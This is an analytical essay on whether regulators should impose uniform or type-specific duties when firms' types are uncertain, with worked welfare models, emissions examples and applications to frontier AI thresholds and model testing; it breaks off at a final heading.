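# Type-Specific or Uniform Duties: Regulating Firms Whose Types Are Uncertain

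## Types, duties and what a regulator can observe

Governments regulate firms largely by imposing duties, such as testing a product, filing a report, admitting an auditor or taking a certain level of care. They can put every firm under the same duty, or they can sort firms or their products into groups and set a duty for each group. Sorting makes it possible to require more of a dangerous plant than of a harmless one. But it also requires information about which firm belongs in which group, and that information can be expensive, wrong, open to manipulation or unavailable. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1980s, mostly with pollution, monopolies and small businesses in mind. Since about 2023 it has come up again for companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence.

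### A workshop, a factory and two AI companies

Suppose a safety rule requires every firm that runs metal presses to write a hazard plan and pay an engineer to check it each year, at a cost of $5,000. A workshop with two presses and a turnover of $500,000 spends 1 per cent of its turnover on complying, while a factory with two hundred presses and a turnover of $50 million spends 0.01 per cent.

Those figures are invented, but real ones look similar. Bickerdyke and Lattimore (1997), in *Reducing the Regulatory Burden*, a staff paper of Australia's Industry Commission, cite a study of what it cost employers to collect income tax from their workers' wages. It was about 0.64 per cent of turnover for the smallest firms and 0.01 per cent for firms with a turnover of 20 million Australian dollars or more. Reading the rules and filling in the forms takes roughly as long in a small firm as in a large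 one. Douglas and Land Pejoska's literature review for the Australian Treasury, *Regulation and small business*, also concluded that rules that ignore firm size cost small firms more relative to their size. It is less clear how much this matters. Bickerdyke and Lattimore put the average small firm's overall disadvantage at perhaps 1 per cent of turnover, on evidence they called sketchy, and thought most regulatory reform should apply to firms of every size.

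Risk matters as well as cost. The factory has a hundred times as many presses on which someone can lose a hand, which is a reason to require more of it. But if the workshop's two presses are old and unguarded, a worker there may be in more danger than anyone in the factory. A lighter rule for small firms would then give less protection to the workers in greater danger.

The same problem arises in AI regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a rule for "frontier developers", the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their sample wording covers companies that spend more than a billion dollars a year on research and development of such models. For a company of that size, a duty to test every model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon would be a minor item in the budget.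 The same duty might put a ten-person start-up that trains a small model to read invoices out of business, and its tests would very probably find nothing.

### The terms

A *type* is a feature of a firm or product that changes which duty is best for it, such as the number of unguarded presses in a factory, but not the colour of the factory's doors. A *duty* is what the law requires of a firm, such as tests, audits, reports or a level of care. Under a *uniform duty*, every firm the law covers must do the same thing at the same level. Under a *type-specific duty*, the content or level of the duty depends on the type that someone has assigned to the firm or product. *Classification* is the act of assigning that type.

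Writers on small business use the word "tiering" for duties that vary with firm size. Bickerdyke and Lattimore point out that any part of a rule can be tiered, including the standard itself, the record-keeping and the monitoring. Firms of different sizes can therefore face the same standard but have very different paperwork to complete.

Regulators often cannot observe the type they care about, so they use a *proxy*, an observable measure that stands in for it, such as turnover or headcount. A *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which a heavier duty begins. For AI models the usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues for this proxy on the grounds that compute is fairly easy to define, measure and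 verify, and that it correlates strongly with capability for a given kind of model.

The weakness is that capability is itself a proxy for risk, just as compute is a proxy for capability. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, definitions with several such layers easily drift from their purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that was trained to reason before answering and could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They judge that it almost certainly fell outside the definition in a California bill of that year, which started from a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

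### Harm types and cost types

People arguing about regulation often conflate two features that both count as types, namely how much harm a firm can cause and what it costs the firm to comply. The two should be kept separate because they affect the best level of a duty in opposite directions. Suppose a duty at level *q* prevents harm worth *hq* and costs the firm *cq*²/2, so that each further step of care costs more than the last. The best level is the one at which the next step would cost as much as the harm it prevents, which gives *q* = *h*/*c*.

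The best level of duty is 1 both for a firm with *h* = 2 and *c* = 2 and for a firm with *h* = 6 and *c* = 6, even though the second is three times as dangerous. If the second firm had a compliance cost of *c* = 2, its best level would be 3. A regulator who measures only harm, or only cost, will set the wrong level for some of these firms.

Because of fixed costs such as the hazard plan, the regulator must also decide whether to cover a firm at all. At its best level, the duty yields a net gain of *h*²/2*c* before these fixed costs, which is 1 for the first firm and 3 for the second. If coverage alone costs each firm 2, the regulator should exempt the first firm and cover the second, even though both would otherwise owe the same level of care.

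Size is an appealing criterion partly because it seems to track both features at once. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue for a compute threshold on the grounds that models trained with more compute are more likely to have dangerous capabilities and that, because compute is expensive, developers who buy a lot of it can also afford to comply.

For some pollutants, the damage from a given amount depends on where the source is, which may have nothing to do with what it costs that source to cut its emissions. Fowlie and Muller, in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, used data from a large American emissions-trading programme to estimate what would have happened if penalties had varied with damage. They were surprised to find that the differentiated scheme did worse than the single permit price the programme actually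 used. When both damages and costs are uncertain, a policy that closely tracks one type can do worse than a cruder policy. The regulator may also not know how the relevant features are related. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, studies a regulator who is unsure how strongly people's demand for a harmful good is correlated with the harm their consumption causes.

### Uniform words, different effects

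The hazard plan requirement is the same for every firm, though it burdens some more than others. Other duties are uniform only in their wording. Under a duty to take due care, for example, someone carrying explosives must do far more than someone carrying a ladder.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, contained a duty of this kind. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The same wording would presumably have required more testing from a developer with a more capable model. Such a duty still depends on classification, because the developer has to judge beforehand how dangerous its model is, and a court may have to judge it again after harm occurs. The duty also wasn't uniform across all developers, since the bill's final version covered only models above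 a compute threshold and a cost threshold.

A law must also specify whether it classifies firms or their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast American financial regulation, where many requirements depend on features of the institution such as its size, with drug regulation, which applies first to each drug. They attribute this difference to the fact that a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, while a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through the manufacturer's later actions.

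Laws can also assign duties by how an AI system is used. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have attached duties to AI systems that affect people's access to things like jobs, credit and insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that its definition of a "decision" was so broad that an employer might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media.

Those who prefer to sort by firm argue that some dangers do not belong to any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or run two models together that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. That argument seems right, but spending is also only a proxy for danger, and a billion-dollar threshold would leave out a company that spends less but has one very dangerous model.

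### Five states of knowledge

How difficult the choice becomes depends mostly on what the regulator can find out.

In the simplest case, the regulator knows each firm's type. An environmental agency can fit the rule to each chimney if it knows where the chimney stands, what harm its smoke does there and what cleaning the smoke would cost. Fowlie and Muller note that under perfect certainty, fitting policy to damage always improves welfare. A uniform duty then needs a justification other than the regulator's ignorance, such as the expense of writing and enforcing many rules.

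More often the regulator can find out a type, but only by paying for checks such as inspections and laboratory tests, and accepting some mistakes. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator who sets prices using the firm's own report of its costs. When the firm reports high costs, the regulator audits it and orders a refund if the true costs turn out lower than the report implied. When the regulator is checking whether a firm is dangerous, it may pass a dangerous firm as safe (a missed case) or treat a safe one as dangerous (a false alarm).

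When the regulator sees only a proxy that the firm controls, such as headcount or turnover, the firm can change it on purpose in response to the rule, whereas a faulty test errs by accident. Douglas and Land Pejoska warn that lighter treatment below a threshold gives small firms a reason not to grow. Kaplow (2019), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, adds that an exemption can draw harmful activity towards the exempt firms. Training compute gives developers a similar opportunity. A developer near the threshold would have a strong interest in whether the total includes the compute that generates artificial training data, or the compute spent on a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, both questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raise.

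Some types are also known only to the firm, and the classic example is its costs. A regulator can still learn such a type by asking, provided that the firm does not gain by lying. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) derives prices and subsidies that depend on the firm's reported costs and give it no incentive to misstate them. This case often overlaps with the previous one. In Kaplow's model of small-firm exemptions, for instance, the regulator cannot observe how productive each firm is.

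Last, some types are not yet known to anyone, including the firm. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no rigorous method could reliably tell, before training, whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities, and LawAI notes that a model's capabilities may not be apparent immediately after development either. No reporting scheme can obtain information that the firm itself lacks, but the law influences whether anyone produces that information. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties in their models if a heavier duty began only once they found one.

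A regulator can be in all five positions with a single company. The few American firms at the frontier (five to ten, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate) are publicly known. Evaluators can test a finished model, though imperfectly. The developer decides how much compute to use, its staff may be the only people who know where its security is weak, and no one can say with confidence what its next model will be able to do. So whether an AI developer's type is observable depends on which feature the duty is based on.

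### How the question developed

Baron and Myerson (1982) treated the regulator's ignorance as part of the problem to be solved, and Baron and Besanko (1984) added audits. *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) turned to lighter rules for small firms and showed that tiered rules can, under certain circumstances, make some parties better off and none worse off. Kolstad (1987), in *Uniformity versus differentiation in regulating externalities*, addressed the general choice between one rule for all and different rules for different cases, where externalities are harms and benefits that fall on outsiders. The theory remained patchy, and Kaplow complained in 2019 that exemptions for small firms had received little theoretical attention even though they exist all over the world.

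In 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks called for safety standards and registration for frontier AI models, but conceded that their definition of such models was too imprecise for a regulator to use. A definition based on dangerous capabilities closely fits the purpose of the law, but someone must assess the danger before anyone can tell whether the law applies. Some of the group preferred to cover any project that aims at novel and broad capabilities.

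Their appendix considers other options. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be simple and objective, but as algorithms improved, increasingly capable models would fall below it. A regulator could instead cover only models expected to outperform the best one already shown to be safe, but a new model might differ from the old one in an important way that nobody had thought to compare. They found none of the approaches fully satisfying. They expected any definition to cover too much, so they wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. Some states have legislated anyway. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an American advocacy group, counts three with statutes on frontier AI safety.

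## What one standard costs when the types are known

If a regulator already knows every firm's type, the only remaining question is how much society loses when the law holds all firms to one standard. That loss is the most society can gain from setting a different standard for each type. The gain is smaller if the regulator has to pay for information or sometimes assigns a firm to the wrong type.

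### Deriving the loss

This section uses the previous section's model with different letters. A duty of stringency *x*, such as the number of safety checks a firm must carry out each month, prevents harm worth *bx* and costs the firm *cx*²/2, so its net benefit is *bx* − *cx*²/2. The firm's type is *b*, which is high for a dangerous firm and low for a safe one. For now, *c* is the same for every firm.

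As before, the best duty for a firm is *b*/*c*, the level at which the next step would cost as much as the harm it prevents. At that level the duty prevents harm worth *b*²/*c* and costs half as much, so the net benefit is *b*²/(2*c*). If every firm has the best duty for its type, the average net benefit is E[*b*²]/(2*c*), where E[ ] means the average over all firms.

Under a uniform duty, *x* must be the same for every firm. The average net benefit is then E[*b*]*x* − *cx*²/2, the same as if every firm had the average *b*. The regulator therefore does best by setting *x* to E[*b*]/*c*, which yields an average net benefit of (E[*b*])²/(2*c*).

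Subtracting one from the other gives (E[*b*²] − (E[*b*])²)/(2*c*). The numerator is the variance of *b*, which is the average squared distance between a firm's *b* and the average *b*. The gain from type-specific duties is therefore Var(*b*)/(2*c*) per firm.

A second way to derive the same result shows more clearly where the loss comes from. A firm whose duty misses its best level by *m* produces a loss of *cm*²/2, so doubling the miss quadruples the loss. Small misses cause very little loss because, near the best level, the last bit of precaution is worth only slightly more or less than it costs. A uniform duty therefore does little damage when it is slightly wrong for every firm, and a lot when it is badly wrong for a few.

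### A worked example

Suppose 20 per cent of firms are dangerous, with *b* = 10, and the other 80 per cent are fairly safe, with *b* = 2. Let *c* = 1. The average *b* is 3.6, so the best uniform duty is also 3.6.

| | Dangerous firms | Safe firms | Average over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms | 20% | 80% | |
| Harm prevented per unit of duty (*b*) | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Best duty for the type | 10 | 2 | 3.6 |
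| Net benefit with that duty | 50 | 2 | 11.60 |
| Net benefit with the uniform duty of 3.6 | 29.52 | 0.72 | 6.48 |
| Loss from uniformity | 20.48 | 1.28 | 5.12 |

Sorting raises welfare from 6.48 to 11.60 per firm, a gain of 5.12. The formula gives the same gain, since the variance of *b* is 10.24 and half of that is 5.12.

In this example, four-fifths of the loss comes from the dangerous firms, which do about a third of what they should, although people who complain about uniform rules usually have over-regulated small firms in mind. The safe firms do almost twice what they should, but the excess is only 1.6 units and the loss at each firm is small.

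Sorting also raises industry's average compliance cost here, from 6.48 to 11.60. The average duty is 3.6 either way, but a dangerous firm's cost rises from 6.48 to 50. The extra spending is worth it because sorting prevents almost twice as much harm as a uniform duty does (23.20 against 12.96). Dangerous firms would still have good reason to lobby for a uniform duty.

Krier (1995), in *On the Topology of Uniform Environmental Standards in a Federal System*, found similar problems in the federal requirement that every American state meet the same minimum air quality. He compared a state with a small, robust population, such as Alaska, to one with a large and frailer population, such as New Jersey. The same level of pollution does more harm in New Jersey, both per person and in total. The cost of cleaning the air also varies with the weather, the terrain and the local industry. A single standard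 will therefore be too strict for some places and too lax for others, unless it is strict enough for every place, in which case it will still be too strict for some. Krier quotes an estimate by Burtraw and Portney that the efficient limit on airborne particulates is nearly 50 per cent higher in Baltimore than in St Louis.

Krier also considers the case for uniformity. One standard is cheaper to write and administer than many, even when the regulator knows every type. In the worked example, sorting is worthwhile only if it adds less than 5.12 per firm to the cost of running the system. Krier doubts that administrative savings could justify the uniform American standards, because federal officials were already granting waivers and later deadlines to areas where compliance was expensive. The officials evidently had much of the information that different standards would require, and thought it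 worth using.

He also takes the worry about fairness seriously. A less uniform policy can raise average welfare and still hurt the poor, who would usually live where the law permits more pollution. The variance formula leaves this out. In the example, the value of the harm prevented for a safe firm's neighbours falls from 7.2 to 4, and this counts as an improvement under the formula because the firm saves more than the neighbours lose.

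### When sorting gains little

If there are two types and a share *p* of firms is dangerous, the variance of *b* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the difference between the two types' values of *b*.

If dangerous firms have *b* = 4 instead of 10, the difference between the types is a quarter as large, and the gain drops from 5.12 to 0.32, a sixteenth of what it was.

If dangerous firms make up 1 per cent of the total instead of 20, the gain from sorting, averaged over all firms, also drops to about 0.32. The best uniform duty is then 2.08, which suits the safe firms almost perfectly but is even further from what the dangerous ones need, so the loss at each dangerous firm rises from about 20 to about 31. The average gain stays small only if the rare firms are not too dangerous. If that 1 per cent had *b* = 100, the gain would be about 47.5 per firm, roughly nine times the original figure.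 A regulator who worries about rare disasters therefore can't dismiss sorting just because nearly all firms are harmless.

If costs rise more steeply, with *c* = 4, the gain from sorting drops to 1.28. Steeper costs bring the best duties closer together (2.5 and 0.5 instead of 10 and 2), so a single duty misses each by less. The total benefit of regulation falls in the same proportion, however, so sorting still accounts for 44 per cent of it. Steeper costs therefore weaken the case for sorting when the gain is compared with the fixed cost of running a more complicated system, but they do not reduce sorting's share of what regulation can achieve.

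Kolstad posed the choice between uniformity and differentiation for externalities in general, where the benefit of each further unit of control may change, as its cost does. So far each unit of duty has prevented the same amount of harm. Suppose instead that the benefit of each further unit falls at a rate *s*, because the firm fixes its worst hazards first. The best duty becomes *b*/(*c* + *s*), and the gain from sorting becomes Var(*b*)/(2(*c* + *s*)). With *s* = 1, the gain in the example halves to 2.56. If the cost and benefit of the next unit converge quickly, the best duties for different types lie close together, and one duty can serve them all tolerably well.

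The model does not fit precautions that work only above some minimum. A 3.6-metre sea wall is close to useless against a ten-metre wave, but in the model it provides 36 per cent of the protection of a ten-metre wall. With such a precaution, a uniform duty set for the average firm can waste nearly everything the dangerous firms spend on it, and the formula then understates the value of sorting firms by type.

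### When firms differ in cost

Suppose now that every firm has *b* = 4, but half of them have *c* = 1 and half have *c* = 4. The best duties are 4 and 1, respectively, which yield an average net benefit of 5. The best uniform duty is 1.6, *b* divided by the average *c*, and it yields 3.2. Under the uniform duty, society loses more than a third of the possible benefit even though all the firms are equally dangerous.

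If *b* and *c* both vary, the differences can add up or cancel out. In the previous section, firms whose harm and cost were both 2 had the same best duty as firms whose harm and cost were both 6, so sorting them would gain nothing. Sorting them by danger alone would be worse than not sorting them. Similarly, Newell and Stavins (2000) argue in *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies* that tailored rules make pollution control cheaper only if they vary along the same characteristics as costs do, with stricter rules for the firms that can comply cheaply. They suggest that lobbying may sometimes help produce this pattern, since firms with high costs have more reason to fight for lighter treatment.

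Newell and Stavins also note that regulators almost never order every source to emit the same absolute amount. They usually limit emissions per unit of output or require the same percentage cut, so a large plant may emit more than a small one. These units account for much of the difference between large and small firms without anyone having to classify them. The remaining differences can still make a uniform standard expensive. Newell and Stavins cite a survey by Tietenberg of ten studies of air pollution control, in which conventional programmes cost between 1.1 and 22 times as much as the cheapest way of meeting the target. The range is so wide that regulators need to look at the particular industry to judge whether uniformity would be cheap or ruinous.

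A regulator can deal with cost types without classifying firms by charging every firm 4 for each unit of precaution it leaves out. Firms with *c* = 1 will then choose a level of 4 and firms with *c* = 4 will choose a level of 1, which is best for both. The charge does not sort firms by harm, because a dangerous firm and a safe one with the same costs respond to it in the same way. This difference between cost and harm matters when interpreting the best-known numbers on uniform regulation.

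### Sulphur dioxide from American power plants

Banzhaf and Chupp (2010), in *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers*, examined whether American states or the federal government should control air pollution from power plants. They simulated the electricity industry to estimate the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide in each of 45 states, raising a tax on emissions from $500 to $6,500 a ton and recording how much each state's plants cut back. They used a second model to track the pollution downwind, estimate the resulting deaths and illnesses, and put a money value on them.

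They then compared three policies. In the ideal policy, each state's plants pay a price per ton equal to the nationwide harm from their pollution. This policy gave net benefits of $59.7 billion over a baseline with no controls. When each state set its own price and counted only the harm within its borders, net benefits were $40.9 billion, a loss of 31.5 per cent. A single national price of $3,912 a ton gave $59.6 billion, a loss of 0.2 per cent. For nitrogen oxides, the losses were 76.2 per cent with state-set prices and 2.32 per cent with a single national price.

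The 0.2 per cent figure is what the country would lose by ignoring differences in harm between states, so it is the one that bears on sorting. The 31.5 per cent loss under state regulation arose because most of the states' pollution blows across the border, not because prices differed between states. On average only 16 per cent of the benefit of cleaner plants stayed within the state, so the states set their prices far too low. A federal regulator who set a different price for each state would not have that problem and would be running the ideal policy.

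The loss is small given how large those differences are. A ton of sulphur dioxide did $1,091 of harm if it came from Maine and $6,199 if it came from California. The single price, around $3,900 a ton, was wrong by 40 per cent on average and was more than three and a half times the harm from a ton in Maine. In the simulation, the first cuts are cheap, but once plants have removed most of their pollution, the cost of removing more rises almost vertically. At that price, most states were already on the steep part, where plants will do nearly the same thing whether the price is $3,000 or $5,000. A steep slope means a large *c*, which makes the loss, Var(*b*)/(2*c*), small. Banzhaf and Chupp also show that the best single price is an average of the states' ideal prices, weighted by how strongly each state's plants respond, so small polluters with steep costs have little influence on it.

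The 0.2 per cent figure can't be generalised to all uniform duties. It comes from a single price, which let plants with different costs cut by different amounts. An order to make the same cut everywhere would have ignored differences in cost as well as harm, and the simulation does not measure that loss. The model also places each state's emissions at one representative point, so it leaves out any gain from treating a plant upwind of a city differently from a remote plant in the same state. And the comparison uses the best possible single price, while actual permit prices had ranged from $100 to $1,600. Muller and Mendelsohn had found larger gains from varying prices, but they measured them against the existing policy. Banzhaf and Chupp reply that raising the single price would capture many of those gains.

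Drinking water looks quite different, because treatment is much cheaper per household in a large system than in a small one and hardly any of the benefit spills over to other places. Banzhaf and Chupp cite a study by Dinan, Cropper and Portney of a national standard that requires the same water quality everywhere. Some households stood to lose up to $774 a year from it.

If the cost of control rises faster and faster, a price that is too high does less damage than one that is too low by the same amount, because firms barely react to the excess. Banzhaf and Chupp regard this as a rigorous version of the precautionary principle, the idea that when in doubt one should control too much rather than too little. But the result is reversed for a duty that orders a specific level of control. Firms must meet it even when the last steps are extremely expensive, so a standard that is too strict does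 more damage than one that is too lax by the same amount.

### When costs differ from what the regulator expected

The formula and the simulation both assume that the regulator knows what compliance will cost, but regulators usually have to set duties before anyone has complied. As the previous section mentioned, Fowlie and Muller found in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources* that penalties based on damage would have lowered welfare in an American emissions-trading programme. They attribute this to the costs of cutting emissions, which appear to have been higher than expected.

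The two-type example can show how better information about harm may lower welfare. It uses fixed duties instead of tradable permits, so it illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct their estimate. The regulator expects *c* = 1 and sets duties of 10 for dangerous firms and 2 for safe ones. But dangerous firms turn out to have *c* = 1.8, so their best duty is about 5.6. The type-specific duty of 10 is 4.4 too high, while the uniform duty of 3.6 would have been only 2 too low. Although the regulator classified every firm correctly, welfare is 3.60 with the type-specific duties and would have been 5.44 with the uniform one.

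In this example, sorting loses its advantage once the dangerous firms' costs are about 59 per cent higher than expected. If every firm's costs exceed expectations by the same proportion, they have to be double what was expected before the uniform duty does better, and by then neither duty is worth having. So the problem is most serious when the regulator has underestimated costs at the firms from which it demands the most. That may be fairly common, because a demanding duty can require a firm to do far more than it has done before, and nobody has much experience of what that costs.

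Mistakes in the other direction do not have this effect, because if the dangerous firms' costs turn out lower than expected, their best duty is higher than 10, even further from the uniform duty of 3.6.

Prices work better than fixed duties under this kind of surprise. Suppose the regulator charges dangerous firms 10 and safe firms 2 for each unit of precaution they leave out. When dangerous firms discover that *c* is 1.8, they cut back to 5.6 on their own, and welfare is 7.16, higher than under either set of fixed duties. A trading programme with a fixed cap lacks this flexibility, because the total that firms may emit stays the same however expensive the cuts become. In Fowlie and Muller's data, penalties that varied with damage also did better as prices than as tradable quantities.

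## The cost of classifying firms and of classifying them wrongly

In the worked example, sorting was worth 5.12 per firm to a regulator who already knew which firms were dangerous. If the regulator has to test the firms first, the cost of the tests and the damage from wrong results reduce that gain, sometimes to nothing.

### What an imperfect test is worth

As before, one firm in five is dangerous (*b* = 10), the rest are fairly safe (*b* = 2), and *c* = 1. The regulator can now test each firm, and the test is right 90 per cent of the time for both types. Of the 200 dangerous firms in every 1,000, the test flags 180 and clears 20. Of the 800 safe firms, it flags 80 and clears 720.

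The regulator now sees only whether a firm has been flagged or cleared. Of the 260 flagged firms, 69 per cent are dangerous, as are 2.7 per cent of the 740 cleared firms. The best the regulator can do is set one duty for each group. The earlier reasoning about uniform duties applies within each group, so the best duty is the group's average *b* divided by *c*, which is 7.54 for flagged firms and 2.22 for cleared ones.

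The gain has the same form as before, except that group averages replace the true types. It is Var(E[*b* | test result])/(2*c*) minus the cost of testing, where E[*b* | test result] is the average *b* among firms with the same result. Here the variance of these averages is 5.45, so the gain before testing costs is about 2.72. If a test costs more than that per firm, the regulator should skip it and apply the uniform duty of 3.6 to every firm.

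An error rate of 10 per cent therefore removes nearly half of the gain. The loss is this large because there are many more safe firms than risky ones, so the tenth of safe firms that are wrongly flagged make up almost a third of the flagged group. At an error rate of 20 per cent, half of the flagged firms are safe, and the test is worth only about 1.36.

| Accuracy of the test | Best duty for flagged firms | Best duty for cleared firms | Net benefit with the best duties | Net benefit with duties of 10 and 2 |
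|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 2 | 11.60 | 11.60 |
| 90% | 7.54 | 2.22 | 9.20 | 8.40 |
| 80% | 6 | 2.47 | 7.84 | 5.20 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 3.6 | 3.6 | 6.48 | −4.40 |

The last column shows the result if the regulator treats the labels as certain and sets a duty of 10 for every flagged firm and 2 for every cleared one. With the 80 per cent test, this yields 5.20, less than the 6.48 from a uniform duty with no test. This approach does better than the uniform duty only if the test is more than 84 per cent accurate.

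Legislators can easily make the mistake of designing the duty for a "high-risk" category with a truly high-risk firm in mind, when the duty will fall on every firm placed in the category, including any that are misclassified. The less reliable the labels are, the further the duties should move towards the average.

A second test helps less than the first. If the regulator tests every firm twice with the 90 per cent test, and the errors are independent, the gain rises from 2.72 to about 3.89, so the second round is worth at most 1.17 per firm. A firm with two conflicting results has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, the same as before any testing. The errors may well not be independent, because a laboratory method that misses a certain hazard the first time will probably miss it again.

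### When a missed case is a disaster

So far, the two kinds of error have been equally bad. Giving a dangerous firm a duty of 2 or a safe firm a duty of 10 misses the firm's best level by 8 and produces a loss of 32. Treating the errors as equal may be tolerable for metal presses, but it doesn't suit a plant that could poison a city.

For grave harms, it is simpler to drop the sliding scale and have the regulator choose between a strict duty and a light one. Let *C* be the cost of imposing the strict duty on a safe firm. Let *M* be the loss from leaving a dangerous firm under the light duty, minus what the strict duty would have cost. If a firm is dangerous with probability *p*, the expected loss is *pM* under the light duty and (1 − *p*)*C* under the strict one. The strict duty is therefore right when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *M*). If *M* equals *C*, the regulator should impose the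 strict duty on any firm that is more likely than not to be dangerous. If *M* is 99 times *C*, the regulator should impose it on any firm with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

A firm that the 90 per cent test has cleared still has a 2.7 per cent (1 in 37) chance of being dangerous. If *M* is more than 36 times *C*, that risk is too high for the light duty, so every firm should bear the strict duty whatever its result, and the test is worth nothing. If *M* is less than about 0.44 times *C*, even flagged firms should have the light duty. The test is worth most when *M* is four times *C*, where a regulator without a test would do equally well by giving every firm the strict duty or every firm the light one. There the test saves 0.64*C* per firm.

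In the variance formula, a greater difference between the types made sorting more valuable. The result differs here because the strict duty has a fixed cost. However dangerous the dangerous firms become, sorting can save at most the cost of needless strictness towards the safe ones, and each dangerous firm it misses reduces that saving.

When missed cases are so costly, reducing the test's misses is more useful than improving its overall accuracy. If the test missed 1 per cent of dangerous firms instead of 10, while still flagging 10 per cent of safe ones, the regulator could rely on it until *M* reached 360 times *C*. Cutting false alarms to 1 per cent while still missing 10 per cent of dangerous firms would raise the limit only from 36 times *C* to about 40. A regulator can often reduce misses just by moving the pass mark. Even a test that flagged 40 per cent of safe firms would be useful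 up to 240 times *C* if it missed only 1 per cent of dangerous ones.

False alarms can matter a good deal, because *C* can be larger than the compliance bill. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model firms that decide whether to operate when courts and regulators can both err in either direction. In one example, a company is considering a nuclear power plant with a relatively safe design, for which further safety investments would achieve nothing. If a court might wrongly hold after an accident that the company should have made them, the company may decide not to build. Suppose the plant is worth 3 to the company and 10 to society, and the company expects wrongful damages of 5. The company then doesn't build, and society loses the 10.

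Schwartzstein and Shleifer's remedy is for a regulator to judge designs beforehand and limit the liability of companies whose designs it finds safe. They would remove that liability altogether if the regulator never clears an unsafe design, or if an unsafe plant without precautions is still better for society than no plant. Otherwise, they would keep some damages, low enough not to deter safe plants but high enough to deter some unsafe ones. They suggest that full protection might be efficient for vaccines and other medicines but not for aircraft.

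The argument holds only if society gains more from the activity than the firm does and the government cannot simply subsidise it. If firms already capture the full value of what they make, court errors alone do not justify this kind of regulation.

### Ruling out rare failures

The calculations above take the test's error rates as given, but establishing them is expensive when failures are rare. Suppose a product fails with probability *q* on each use. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*qn*) when *q* is small. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *q*, a tester needs this chance to be under 5 per cent, because otherwise a product that fails at rate *q* could too easily have produced the same clean record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the tester needs about 3/*q* trials without a failure.

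Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes 3 million. If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises to about 4.7/*q*.

The number of trials depends much more on how rare the failures are than on how serious a missed case is. Suppose that 20 per cent of products are dangerous and fail with probability *q* in each trial, while the others never fail. After *n* clean trials, the odds that a product is dangerous fall from 1/4 to e^(−*qn*)/4, and the regulator can allow the light duty once these odds are below *C*/*M*. This takes about 3.2/*q* trials if *M* is 100 times *C*, and about 7.8/*q* if *M* is 10,000 times *C*. Multiplying *M* by a hundred therefore requires only 2.4 times as many trials. But if *M* stays the same and the failures become a hundred times rarer, each doing a hundred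 times the damage, the regulator needs a hundred times as many trials.

In civil aviation, the permitted failure probability for a function such as flight control is one in a billion per hour, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). By the 3/*q* rule, demonstrating this from experience would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. For certification, the industry's software standard, DO-178, instead requires manufacturers to follow a strict development process and document each step.

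Levy and Perl find that regulators of artificial intelligence have not taken the first step of setting an acceptable failure rate, *q*. The EU's AI Act and the risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, both call for developers to show that risky systems are acceptably safe, but neither gives a value for *q*. Without one, nobody can calculate how much testing is enough. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the acceptable rate and the range of inputs it applies to, and that a statistical test then establish whether a system meets it.

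The test they favour, called RoMA, is meant to avoid the enormous number of trials. The tester makes many small random changes to an input and records, each time, the confidence score the system gives its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to do so, the tester can estimate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error, even if no error occurred in the sample.

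That saving comes entirely from the assumption about the shape of the distribution, and rare failures lie in the tail, where a sample provides the least evidence about that shape. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold, giving the example of language models that receive text with random typing errors. Their estimates were within 1 per cent of the exactly calculated probabilities for small collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons. If that means one percentage point, the comparison is good evidence that the method can estimate failure rates of a few per cent, but almost no evidence that it can estimate rates of one in a billion.

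Averaging over a random sample of inputs extends the result from single inputs to a whole category, and a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the sampling error. Under this bound, getting the error below one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence takes about 1.5 million inputs, far more than the 3,000 trials without a failure that would rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand.

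RoMA also treats failures as accidents, so it does not cover deliberate attacks. An attacker searches for inputs that fail, which means the trials are no longer random draws. Trials can also lack independence in ordinary use. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent when only minor details of wording or layout changed. Three thousand trials without a failure on one phrasing of a request may therefore be very weak evidence about another phrasing.

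### Who pays for classification, and when

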